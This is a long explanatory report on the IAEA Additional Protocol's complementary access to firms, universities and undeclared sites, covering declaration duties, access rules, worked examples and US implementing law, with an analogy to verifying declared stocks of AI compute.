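# Short-notice IAEA access to private firms, universities and undeclared sites, and its lessons for finding undeclared AI compute

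## What is complementary access?

Complementary access allows inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to enter places beyond the nuclear plants they routinely inspect, usually at a day's notice. States grant it by accepting the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the agreements under which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the protocol's model text in May 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme. The protocol opens places such as company workshops and university laboratories to inspectors, including some that have never held uranium or plutonium.

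Suppose a university laboratory studies how to separate isotopes with lasers, a possible route to enriched uranium, but experiments only on a harmless stand-in element. Its government has declared the laboratory to the IAEA. An IAEA analyst reads an article by the laboratory's staff and notices equipment that does not fit the government's description. The Agency asks the government to explain, but the answer does not resolve the discrepancy. The Agency then sends a written notice giving its reasons for seeking access and listing what its inspectors will do. The inspectors arrive at least 24 hours later, during working hours. Government officials may accompany them but may not delay them. The inspectors look around, take radiation readings, wipe surfaces to collect particles and read any production or shipping records relevant to safeguards. Within sixty days, the Agency must tell the government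 what it did. Each of these steps follows the text of the model Protocol, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces in full.

The IAEA notifies the government, so the university learns of the request indirectly. Under the U.S. Code, access may take place only after the government has given the owner, operator or occupant its own written notice, which it must issue as soon as possible after receiving the IAEA's request. The people who run the laboratory may therefore have less than a day to prepare.

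### The treaty and the basic agreement

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation whose Statute, in force since July 1957, gives it the task of spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy while ensuring, so far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. According to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the Agency applies safeguards, its measures for verifying a state's nuclear commitments, through agreements with states. The Statute itself gives inspectors no general right to enter a country.

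For most countries, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turns that choice into a duty. The Treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA verify the promise. In exchange, these states keep the right to develop nuclear energy and to trade in equipment and know-how, and all parties, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and the IAEA safeguards only the materials and plants there that each country's agreements specify.

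A state without nuclear weapons meets its Treaty duty by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The agreement covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on the state's territory or under its control. This material includes uranium, thorium and plutonium, but not ore still in the ground or at the mill. The state reports what it holds and where, and inspectors check the reports. To judge how much missing material would matter, the Agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

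Ordinary inspections centre on facilities. A facility is a reactor, an enrichment or reprocessing plant, another plant of a listed type, or any place that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the figure is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 25 kilograms of uranium at 20% is one effective kilogram (25 × 0.2² = 1). Ten tonnes of natural uranium is also one effective kilogram. A physics department with a few kilograms of natural uranium is far below this threshold. Safeguards officials call such a place a "location outside facilities", and it still belongs in the state's nuclear accounts.

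The state defines a site around each facility and each location outside facilities. The site includes the rooms that hold nuclear material and associated buildings such as waste stores and workshops. Under the Protocol, the state must supply a map of the site and describe every building on the site.

The Protocol also relies heavily on environmental sampling, the collection of wipes, soil, water, vegetation or air to find traces of nuclear material. Enriching uranium or dissolving spent fuel sheds microscopic particles that are hard to clean away completely, and their isotopes can show what kind of work was done. Inspectors can sample at and around one chosen place, but the Agency may not ask to sample across a wide area in search of an unknown plant until the Board has approved the method.

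### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if the things on it are as the state described them. Inspectors can check this by visiting the listed places, which is laborious but finite work. For example, if a state reports 400 fuel assemblies in a reactor's cooling pond, inspectors count them, measure a sample and check that the Agency's seals are intact.

A declaration is complete if it includes everything the state had to report. Inspectors learn almost nothing about an undeclared building elsewhere in the country by counting fuel assemblies in a declared site's pond. They have no list of omitted places to check, and if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places. In its glossary, the IAEA says it aims for credible assurance and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

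The glossary gives an example of a route to a bomb that combines the two problems. A state diverts spent fuel from a declared store, secretly separates the plutonium at a declared plant, then turns it into metal at an undeclared location. An accurate count of the fuel at the store should reveal the diversion. To catch the secret separation, inspectors must look for misuse of a plant they already visit. They will not find the metal workshop unless something leads them to it.

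The comprehensive agreement has always covered material that a state should declare but doesn't, so the Agency was formally responsible from the start for checking that declarations were complete. In practice, by the IAEA's own account, its system concentrated on what states declared until Iraq's hidden weapons programme, and then inconsistencies in what North Korea had declared, showed the danger of this. The Agency could make some of the needed changes under its existing powers, but others required new authority from states, which the Protocol provides. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) singles out complementary access among the field measures for detecting undeclared nuclear activity. Analysts at headquarters also look for such activity by collecting and comparing information about each state.

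### Three classes of place

Governments have already declared to the IAEA many of the companies and universities that inspectors may enter. A factory that makes parts for enrichment centrifuges may hold no nuclear material, and so not be a safeguarded facility, but its government must still report it under the Protocol and describe the scale of its operations. The government must also declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material if it funds, authorises or controls that research. If a private firm or university does enrichment or reprocessing research independently, the government must make "every reasonable effort" to report it.

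The places open to complementary access fall into three classes, and the inspectors' rights differ from one to another.

**On a site**, inspectors may ask to see any place within the boundary, even one unrelated to nuclear material, and they need no prior suspicion. The Agency chooses places selectively, to assure itself that nothing undeclared is going on there, and may not work through the buildings mechanically. If inspectors are already on the site for an ordinary inspection, the notice can be as short as two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. At a university with a research reactor, for example, inspectors may ask to see a chemistry building inside the site boundary just as they may ask to see the reactor hall.

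A **Protocol-declared location** is a place that the state has reported under the Protocol and that lies outside any site. These locations include uranium mines, stores of uranium meant for non-nuclear uses, centrifuge-parts factories and enrichment research laboratories. The Agency may visit the mines and uranium stores selectively, much as it does places on a site. It may visit the factories and laboratories only if it has a question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, or finds an inconsistency in it. If the state is unable to provide access to a factory or laboratory, it must try without delay to satisfy the Agency by other means.

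**At an undeclared location.** The Agency chooses a place that the state has not reported. The state may have nothing to hide there, since states don't have to report places such as shoe factories. Undeclared nuclear *activities*, as the IAEA uses the term, are more serious because the state was required to report them and did not. The Agency again needs a question or an inconsistency to request access, and its inspectors start by taking environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results don't settle the matter. A state that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to help at adjacent places or in some other way.

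Complementary access is therefore weakest at the kind of place where a hidden plant would most likely be. Governments wanted protection against open-ended searches of private property, so inspectors have the most freedom at sites the state has already declared.

In all three classes, the state may ask for managed access, meaning agreed limits on what inspectors see or record, to protect trade secrets, safety or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Those limits must not stop the Agency from carrying out the checks it needs to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear work at the location.

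### Which states have accepted it

By the IAEA's count, the Protocol was in force for 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements on 30 June 2025, and 138 of those 144 had comprehensive agreements. The other six are the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols contain only the measures each state agreed to.

Guinea and Somalia have joined since. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the IAEA's Board in June 2026, congratulated both on bringing a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol into force that year. Adding them to the June 2025 count gives at least 146 states by late 2026, 140 of them with comprehensive agreements. At the end of 2024, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* listed four states with no comprehensive agreement in force. Of those four, only Equatorial Guinea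 and South Sudan appear to remain without one.

The number of states that have adopted the Protocol is a poor measure of how much nuclear industry it reaches. In mid-2025, 99 states had a "small quantities protocol", a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material, and many of the Protocol's adherents are among them. One state outside the Protocol with an enrichment programme matters far more to the Agency's work than a dozen without a reactor. Iran, the obvious example, applied the Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). Syria, where questions about past nuclear activities remain open, has no Protocol in force either, and the European Union has urged it to conclude one without delay.

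### The broader conclusion

A state that accepts the Protocol can receive a stronger finding from the IAEA, which publishes its findings each year for every state under safeguards. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can normally report only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to its summary of 2024, the IAEA reached this finding for 31 states without a Protocol. If a state has both instruments in force, the IAEA can find that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This is called the broader conclusion, and the IAEA first drew it in 1999.

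To draw the broader conclusion about a state, Agency staff evaluate everything they know about it, including what inspectors saw during complementary access. They must find no sign of diverted declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared places, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Because all three findings are negative, the conclusion is only about as reliable as the search behind it. After reaching the conclusion, the Agency can reduce routine inspection at some of the state's facilities.

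For 2025 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, the same number as for 2024, and was still evaluating another 63. The Agency has the legal tools to check those 63 but has not yet satisfied itself that nothing is missing, which can take years and does not imply wrongdoing. A state can also lose the conclusion after receiving it. The European Union regretted that the Agency had again been unable to draw it for Ukraine, where conditions beyond the government's control keep inspectors from verifying some of the declared material. The Agency found nothing there to raise a proliferation concern, but it cannot vouch for all of a country's nuclear material while its inspectors cannot reach part of the declared stock.

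### The same question for AI

An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would also face the completeness problem. Developers make a large AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. The biggest runs use thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The chips are housed in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. Compute is the computing capacity this provides, measured in chips or in the arithmetic operations they perform. Suppose states agreed to cap the size of training runs, or to report every large stock of chips. Inspectors could visit each data centre on a state's list, count the chips and perhaps check what they were running. If every number matched, the declaration would be correct,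 but the inspectors would still not know whether the state or one of its companies had more chips somewhere else.

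## Which firms, universities and factories can inspectors enter?

Inspectors' right to enter a workshop, and their powers inside, depend mainly on what its government must declare about it. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) is the template for each country's own protocol. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement can choose whether to conclude a protocol, but any protocol it concludes must contain every measure in the model. Article 2 lists the information a government must provide. Article 5 groups places according to that information, and Article 6 sets out different powers for inspectors in each group.

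### Research that governments must declare

Article 2.a.(i) requires the government to declare state-linked research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, stating where the work takes place and describing it in general terms. The fuel cycle here means converting and enriching uranium, making fuel, developing reactors, reprocessing spent fuel, and processing intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233.

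The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain that engineers can bring a centrifuge, or a column for separating plutonium, to an advanced stage before they put any nuclear material in it. A nuclear inspectorate therefore has reason to care about laboratories without uranium, because it would discover this work late if it tracked only nuclear material.

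The guidelines are advisory. Under them, a state is involved in any research that it owns, funds, administers or licenses. Their sample declarations for an invented country, Ruritania, include a privately funded study of laser enrichment, which belongs under 2.a.(i) because a government laboratory does the work. Another entry under 2.a.(i) is reactor software that a university is writing with money from private utilities and a ministry.

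Purely private research falls under Article 2.b.(i), which covers only enrichment, reprocessing and the waste processing described above. A company that designs ovens for fuel pellets with its own money, without a state licence and without handling uranium, need not appear in any research declaration. Even for enrichment, the government need only make "every reasonable effort" to report private work, since it may not know about every project. But if national law requires an enrichment company to hold a licence for its research, the IAEA counts the state as involved, and the government must report the research under Article 2.a.(i). The guidelines say that state involvement is sometimes hard to determine and recommend settling doubtful cases with the Agency.

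Nuclear-weapon states can have much weaker obligations. Under the protocol published by the UK Government (2024), Britain declares state-linked research only if it is done for or with a country without nuclear weapons, or is otherwise relevant to one. It declares listed manufacturing only if the work is linked to such a country's fuel cycle. On that wording, a British centrifuge workshop that supplied only British plants could go undeclared.

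Governments don't have to report most of the university physics and chemistry that might one day help someone enrich uranium. Article 18 excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", along with work on medical and agricultural applications, industrial radioisotopes, health and environmental effects, and improved maintenance. For other projects, the IAEA suggests asking whether the research, if it succeeded, would have a direct application, and whether that application relates directly, at least in part, to developing one of the listed fuel-cycle processes. If both answers are yes, the government should report the project.

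A government should report a chemist's measurements of reaction rates if they will be used to design a process for reprocessing spent fuel, but need not if they will help to recover a medical isotope from an irradiated target. It should also report computer simulations that serve the development of a listed process. Research on removing heat from a reactor that has lost its coolant counts too, because safety is part of designing a reactor. The government need not report a study of how low doses of radiation affect health over many years.

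Whether a laboratory must report its research depends on the purpose of the work. Honest researchers can easily apply this test, but outsiders will find it hard to check their answer. Two laboratories with the same lasers can have different reporting duties, and the best evidence of the difference may be what the researchers say they are trying to do.

### Factories and equipment

Article 2.a.(iv) covers factories by requiring a government to describe the scale of operations at every location engaged in one of the fifteen activities in Annex I. Several of these activities relate to enrichment, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling gas centrifuges, making diffusion barriers and building laser-based separation systems. Others produce control rods, zirconium tubes, heavy water or very pure graphite for reactors. The list also includes making flasks for transporting spent fuel, making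 machines for chopping it up, and building hot cells, which are shielded enclosures where operators handle radioactive material by remote control.

Annex I is specific enough for a manufacturer to check its own products. Graphite counts if its purity is better than 5 parts per million boron equivalent and its density exceeds 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. Hot cells count if they total at least 6 cubic metres and their shielding is at least equivalent to half a metre of dense concrete. A company that makes listed items belongs in the declaration whoever its customers are, even if it exports everything it makes. In one Ruritanian entry, a metals company can make about 1,000 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite a year and operates at about 60% of capacity. All but about 10 tonnes of its output goes to non-nuclear uses, but the government still declares the factory.

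The list has gaps. The only centrifuge part it names is the rotor tube, the thin-walled cylinder that spins. States do not have to report a company for making other parts, such as the disc-shaped baffles inside the rotor. They also do not have to report a factory that could make rotor tubes but is not making any, because the IAEA asks for actual production, not general capability. The Board of Governors can expand the list without a new treaty by amending the annexes on the advice of a working group of experts. A change takes effect four months after the Board adopts it.

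Declarations also lag behind events. A government has 180 days after its protocol enters into force to submit its first declarations. It then sends most updates for each calendar year by 15 May of the next. If a rotor-tube factory opens in January 2026, the government need not declare it until May 2027, about sixteen months later.

The Agency also learns about this industry from export reports. Under Article 2.a.(ix), every quarter governments report exports of the equipment and non-nuclear material listed in Annex II. That annex is longer than Annex I and covers, among other things, reactor vessels, reprocessing equipment and components especially designed for gas centrifuges. So the Agency can have a record of the baffle maker's exports even though it has none of the factory. The exporting government must also state where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use the goods.

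The importing government has to respond only if the Agency asks, and then has sixty days. The 1997 text garbled this clause, but a correction to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998) made clear that the importing state confirms what another state has reported. According to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), IAEA staff had earlier suggested verifying certain imports, but the idea was dropped before formal negotiations began in 1996.

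A confirmed import can still lead to a visit. Once the importing government has identified the buyer's premises, the IAEA may seek access to them to resolve an outstanding question. It therefore asks importing states for enough detail to support an access request. Inspectors need some other basis for visiting the exporter's factory, such as the factory's place in Annex I.

In the European Union, national governments and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, may share these duties for a company. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998) gives the text for thirteen member states and Euratom. National governments declare research, listed manufacturing and equipment exports. Euratom declares mines and stocks of unprocessed uranium and thorium, and both describe the sites. To visit a declared laboratory or factory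 outside a site, the Agency notifies only the national government.

### The access rules

Article 5 gives inspectors rights of entry based on these declarations. The table lists the rules for each class of place, with the relevant article in brackets.

| Place | What justifies a visit | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a site (5.a.i) | The Agency's own selection, with no question needed | 24 hours; two hours, or exceptionally less, alongside an inspection or design check on that site | Look around, take environmental samples and radiation readings, apply seals | No substitute: the state must provide access |
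| Declared mines, ore-processing plants, uranium and thorium stocks, exempted material and certain waste (5.a.ii) | The Agency's own selection, with no question needed | 24 hours | Look around, count and measure nuclear material, take samples and radiation readings, read records of the material's quantity, origin and disposition | No substitute: the state must provide access |
| Decommissioned nuclear plants and laboratories (5.a.iii) | The need to confirm that the place is decommissioned | 24 hours | The same as on a site | No substitute: the state must provide access |
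| Protocol-declared laboratories, Annex I factories, confirmed import addresses and places described under Article 2.b, all outside sites (5.b) | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | 24 hours | Look around, take environmental samples and radiation readings, read relevant production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the Agency by other means |
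| Any undeclared location (5.c) | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | 24 hours | Take environmental samples; look around and take radiation readings only if the results leave the matter open | Every reasonable effort, without delay, at adjacent places or by other means |
| Places chosen for wide-area sampling (9) | Board approval of the method and procedures, then consultation with the state | Left to the procedures the Board approves | Take environmental samples at a set of places | Every reasonable effort at alternative places |

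If a company shuts a plant and removes the nuclear material, the plant is "closed-down" but still part of a site. Inspectors may visit it without having a question to resolve. It becomes "decommissioned" only when the equipment essential for its use is gone or disabled. After that, the Agency may visit only as far as needed to confirm that status.

The right-hand column matters a good deal for private premises outside sites. The Protocol does not define when a state is "unable" to provide access, or list acceptable substitutes. An obvious case of inability is when a government cannot obtain a warrant that its law requires. A government that could provide access but refuses is a different case, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists denial of access as a possible anomaly.

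### Before and during a visit

Under Article 4, the Agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what governments declare. It therefore cannot visit every declared laboratory in turn, or a fixed share of them each year. If a laboratory is outside a nuclear site and its declaration raises no questions, inspectors may never visit it.

The Protocol does not define a "question" or an "inconsistency" either, and the threshold looks low. The Agency needs either a doubt about whether the declaration is correct and complete or information that does not fit it. It does not have to show wrongdoing. An export record with no matching project in the buyer's country would probably be enough.

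The Agency must then let the state explain, normally before asking to visit. It already routinely asks governments for clarification under Article 2.c, and notes that their replies may make a visit unnecessary. The Agency can ask to visit first if waiting would defeat the purpose of access, for example because someone could move the equipment. Even then, it may not draw a conclusion about the question until the state has had a chance to answer.

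The usual minimum notice is 24 hours. According to the IAEA, routine inspections under the basic agreement require the same notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, but a week's notice elsewhere.

The two-hour rule allows more surprise on a nuclear site. Because the Agency may carry out some routine inspections unannounced, inspectors could in principle arrive at a nuclear plant without warning and ask to enter a neighbouring workshop on the same site two hours later. No comparable rule exists for factories outside the site.

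The Agency gives written reasons with each notice, which makes it accountable for its requests and helps a cooperative government find the right people and papers. But a dishonest government can learn from those reasons what the Agency has noticed. It could remove a laser or a filing cabinet within a day, though it probably couldn't clean every surface of microscopic particles in that time.

Government escorts may accompany the inspectors, and the state may agree to a visit outside working hours or ask for managed access. If the visit concerned a question or inconsistency, the Agency must report its results within thirty days of establishing them.

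### Sampling a whole region

All the access described so far requires the Agency to know which place it wants to inspect. Under Article 9, inspectors would instead collect air, water, soil or vegetation at a set of places and use the results to judge whether undeclared nuclear work was going on anywhere in the area. This wide-area environmental sampling is the part of the Protocol best suited to finding a hidden plant whose location the Agency does not know.

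Before seeking such access, the Agency must consult the state and get the Board's approval for both the method and the procedures. The text gives no reason for requiring approval of the procedures, but its structure suggests that they are needed because Article 4's rules on notice, written reasons and working hours apply only to access under Article 5. Without further procedures, a state would be agreeing on unknown terms to a search across its territory, which the Agency could conduct without having a question about any particular place. The Protocol also restricts other new techniques. At an undeclared location, inspectors may use methods beyond those listed only if the state agrees. Everywhere else under Article 5, additional methods must be technically feasible and approved by the Board.

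The Board does not appear to have given its approval. The IAEA's 2022 glossary, published 25 years after the Board adopted the Protocol, still describes approval as a condition for seeking wide-area access. The glossary does not say that approval was lacking, but its definition would probably mention approval if the Board had given it.

### A private laser-enrichment start-up

Suppose a start-up funded entirely by private investors is developing lasers that could separate uranium-235 from other uranium isotopes, and is testing them on a different metal. The company has no uranium, so inspectors would have no material to count in an ordinary inspection.

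The research applies directly to enrichment, so it is not basic research. Because the state neither funds nor licenses it, it falls under Article 2.b.(i), and the government must make every reasonable effort to report it. Ruritania's sample declaration includes a very similar case, in which a private company is developing lasers to separate uranium isotopes in atomic vapour.

Different rules would apply to the company as it grew. A ministry grant or a licence would move the research to Article 2.a.(i). If the company began to manufacture or assemble the laser systems described in the annexes, the state would also have to declare the scale of that work under Article 2.a.(iv). Bringing in uranium would matter more, because the state would then have to account for it under its basic safeguards agreement. If the company customarily used uranium for enrichment work, its premises could become a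 site, which inspectors could visit selectively without first having a question to resolve.

Suppose the company has not reached that point, and its engineers present a conference paper describing a much larger laser system than the government declared. If the government cannot explain the difference, the Agency can request access under Article 5.b. Uranium on the inspectors' wipes would contradict the claim that the company had used only a different metal.

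If the government had never heard of the company, the workshop would be an undeclared location, and inspectors could at first only take environmental samples. The Agency would do better to ask the government about the company before requesting access. Once the government had investigated and reported the company under Article 2.b.(i), Article 5.b would apply and inspectors could look around from the start. A government that answers fully therefore opens its companies to closer inspection than one that keeps quiet. This gives governments a reason to withhold information, although ignoring a direct question would make the Agency more concerned.

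A university group could own the same lasers and have nothing to declare if it used them to separate isotopes for medicine, because work with no fuel-cycle application would fall outside Article 2. Research on using such a method for enrichment would have to be declared. In Ruritania's declaration, the government reports a study of whether a laser method that a university had developed for separating stable isotopes would work for uranium enrichment.

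### A factory that makes centrifuge parts

Inspectors' access to a factory can depend on where it is as well as what it makes. In the Ruritanian sample, the company Rotating Machines makes rotor tubes and assembles centrifuges in a building on a nuclear research site. The government declares this work under Article 2.a.(iv), but because the building is on a site, Article 5.a.(i) governs access, and the Agency can select the building without having a question about it. If inspectors are already on the site for an inspection, they can ask to enter with two hours' notice.

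If the same company moved to an industrial estate, its government would still declare the same production. But inspectors could then enter only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and only with at least 24 hours' notice. If the state could not provide access, it could try to satisfy the Agency in some other way, perhaps by producing documents or arranging a meeting with the managers.

The move would also let inspectors read the factory's production and shipping records. Article 6 allows this at a declared factory outside a site, but does not include those records in its list for places on a site. For a factory that handles no uranium, the records may be more useful than wipes or radiation readings. Suppose the government declares 20 rotor tubes, but the company has bought enough material for 150. A clean wipe would not reveal what happened to the other 130. Shipping records might show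 where they went, which would give the Agency another location to check.

A factory that makes only baffles is harder for inspectors to enter. If it is outside any site and no other part of Article 2 covers it, it is an undeclared location. The Agency would need a question about the state's declaration to justify access, and its inspectors would have to begin with environmental samples. Sampling is a poor test for a factory that has never held uranium, because the samples would be clean whether it made centrifuge baffles or something else.

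If the samples are clean, the Agency could reasonably argue that they had not resolved its question, and inspectors could then look around the site. The state could dispute this, because the Protocol does not specify who decides whether the results have settled the matter. Even then, inspectors can examine production records only if the state agrees to this as an additional measure.

### A warehouse nobody has declared

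Suppose trade data show a shipment of specialised vacuum pumps arriving at a trading company's warehouse near a port. The state has declared neither the warehouse nor any project that would use the pumps.

A government may quite properly not have given the Agency a warehouse's address, even if the warehouse holds some uranium. For uranium not yet pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment, Article 2.a.(vi) requires the government to identify each location holding more than 10 tonnes. The government reports locations holding between 1 and 10 tonnes only as a national total, and only if that total exceeds 10 tonnes. If the warehouse were listed as holding more than 10 tonnes, inspectors could visit it selectively under Article 5.a.(ii), without first having a question to resolve.

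For an unlisted warehouse, the Agency has to use Article 5.c. The pumps are inconsistent with the government's account of its nuclear programme, so the Agency asks for an explanation. The government replies that the pumps are for a food-packaging plant but cannot name the plant. The Agency then sends written notice, and inspectors arrive at least a day later to collect samples.

At least two IAEA inspectors take the samples. One handles the ultraclean cloth and the other assists without touching it. Before going in, they wipe their own hands and clothing so that the laboratory can tell whether they brought any contamination with them. The laboratory screens the samples for uranium, plutonium and other telltale elements, and can then analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

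Inspectors will therefore probably have left before anyone knows whether they are entitled to look around. While they are taking samples, the Agency has no right to carry out a visual inspection. An inspector wiping a shelf can hardly avoid seeing what is on it, but cannot require anyone to open a closed crate. If the sample results do not resolve the question, inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors, which would usually require a second visit. If the state cannot let them in at all, it must try to help at adjacent places, where samples from a loading yard or a drain might still be useful.

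The Agency has a better option when a warehouse is close to a nuclear site. Under Article 2.b.(ii), it can name a place outside the site that it thinks may serve the site's work, and ask the government what happens there and who is responsible. Ruritania's sample answer describes two sheet-metal warehouses beside a railway, 2.4 kilometres from a nuclear site, where the state railway stores heavy transport casks. It also covers a private machine-tool company nearby and warns that inspectors would find some of its equipment under covers. As Article 5.b is worded, a place described in this way counts as declared, so if a question remained, inspectors could look around and read relevant shipping records on their first visit.

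A government with nothing to hide can also shorten the process under Article 8 by offering more access than the Protocol requires or by asking the Agency to check a particular place. The Agency must make every reasonable effort to act on such a request without delay. The government could invite inspectors to open the crates on the first day. If it did not, and the samples and later visit did not explain the pumps, the Agency could still consider a special inspection, an extra inspection under the basic safeguards agreement that can reach places beyond those inspectors routinely visit.

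## How does the Protocol bind a private company?

The Protocol is an agreement between a state and the IAEA, and it places no duty on companies or universities. Article 5 obliges the state to provide access. If the owner of a laser workshop refuses to let inspectors in, only the state can be in breach of the Protocol, and whether the inspectors get in depends on what national law allows the government to do. A state that accepts the Protocol therefore needs laws that require firms to report their work and admit inspectors, and that allow the government to enforce access within a day.

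Governments usually closely regulate places that hold nuclear material, so they rarely lack the authority to let inspectors in. They have much less authority over a metalworking firm that has never touched uranium. Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, gives private ownership as the usual reason why a state would be "unable to provide" access to such a place. Hirsch thinks a state meets this standard only if access would conflict with a fundamental law, such as its constitution. Otherwise, a government with something to hide could use its own domestic law as an excuse. But the Protocol's text contains no such test, so a government could still argue that an ordinary privacy statute made it unable to provide access.

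### How companies learn of their duties

The United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006 gives the U.S. government the powers it needs to carry out the Protocol. Under that Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008), which cover most private firms. The rules apply to everyone in the country except certain government locations and firms licensed by nuclear regulators, which have parallel rules.

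A company has to work out for itself whether the rules cover it. The Bureau publishes handbooks, forms and a telephone number, and an unsure firm can ask it for a ruling. Reports for each year are due by 31 January, and the government has until 15 May to compile them and send its declaration to the IAEA. When the rules took effect on 31 October 2008, firms already doing reportable work had until 1 December to file. A graphite maker that had never dealt with a nuclear regulator might easily have missed that deadline.

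From a Commerce Department study and Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews, the government estimated that it should expect 119 locations and 10 nuclear sites, few enough that officials could telephone them all. The Bureau also periodically asks firms for information, which they must supply within 30 days under the rule reproduced in Lexaris' *Compliance review*. It expected to make about 25 such requests a year. These requests are of little use for finding a company the Bureau has never heard of. The law penalises only wilful failure to report, so a firm that is honestly unaware of the rules goes unpunished, and its activities are missing from the declaration.

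Other countries have had similar trouble reaching firms and universities. *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Rockwood, 2018) surveyed 20 states and Euratom. The respondents reported having to change laws and regulations, and to train or inform plant operators and research institutions. The extra work was heaviest at the start, and participants advised other states to invest early in making people aware of the rules.

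Some governments need help with the Protocol before they can advise others on it. *The Additional Protocol*, by the non-governmental organisation VERTIC, attributes the Protocol's slow uptake partly to poor understanding of what signing it involves. VERTIC offered to assess countries' existing legislation and help them put the Protocol into practice. Between 2013 and 2016 it sent experts to Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon and Zambia.

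### From the IAEA's notice to the company gate

The American rules set out the whole sequence in unusual detail. The table follows eCFR's *Complementary Access* (2008), the online text of the federal regulations on visits. The final deadline comes from the Bureau's 2008 rule.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The IAEA queries the U.S. declaration, and the Bureau passes the question to the company | 15 days for the company to answer, unless the Bureau sets another deadline |
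| The IAEA tells the U.S. Government that it wants to visit | At least 24 hours before inspectors arrive |
| The Bureau sends the company a written notice | As soon as possible after hearing from the IAEA |
| The company says whether it consents and whether it wants help preparing | Four hours |
| If the company has not consented, the Bureau seeks a warrant | Whatever remains of the notice period |
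| The company briefs the inspectors when they arrive | No more than one hour |
| The IAEA tells the government what its inspectors did | 60 days |
| The IAEA reports its findings | 30 days after reaching them |
| The company corrects its report, if the IAEA's visit raised further questions | 30 days after hearing from the Bureau |

Suppose the IAEA's request reaches Washington at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, for a visit at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. Under the rules, the Bureau still sends its notice to the company by fax. If that takes an hour, the company has until 2 p.m. to reply. If the company refuses at 2 p.m., the Bureau has 19 hours to get a warrant, most of them outside office hours. If the Bureau can't reach anyone at the company, it may post the notice on the premises.

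The notice gives the purpose of the visit, the reason for choosing the location, the planned activities, the expected start and length, and the inspectors' names. The company may ask the Bureau for a free advance team to help it prepare, but according to the rules, a team may not be available with only 24 hours' notice.

In practice, a company's best warning is the IAEA's earlier request for clarification. A manager who gets a question about last year's production figures has up to 15 days to realise that a visit might follow. Hirsch points out that government lawyers can use the same period to start preparing a warrant application. If the IAEA skips the request because waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit, the entire legal process has to fit into the final day before the visit.

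### Consent, warrants and penalties

Under the U.S. Code, the owner, operator or occupant may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a federal judge for an administrative search warrant, which authorises a regulatory inspection, not a criminal investigation. The judge normally hears only the government's side.

The government must submit an affidavit stating that the visit complies with the Protocol, promising that inspectors will stay within their powers under Article 6, and listing the areas, items and documents to be searched. It must also justify its choice of location in one of two ways. It can show probable cause, based on specific evidence, that information someone had to report is wrong or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of this. Or it can show that it chose the location under a reasonable general plan based on "specific neutral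 criteria". American regulators use such plans to justify inspecting businesses they don't suspect of anything.

Neither ground fits the Protocol perfectly. The IAEA may ask to visit an off-site factory because it has a question about the declaration, and a question can fall well short of probable cause. A neutral plan is also an awkward basis, since the Agency chose this factory for a particular reason and may not visit factories systematically. The United States could probably persuade a judge in most cases, because an inconsistency that remains after the IAEA has asked for clarification is some evidence of a faulty report. In a weak case, though, it might be "unable" to provide access and have to satisfy the IAEA in some other way.

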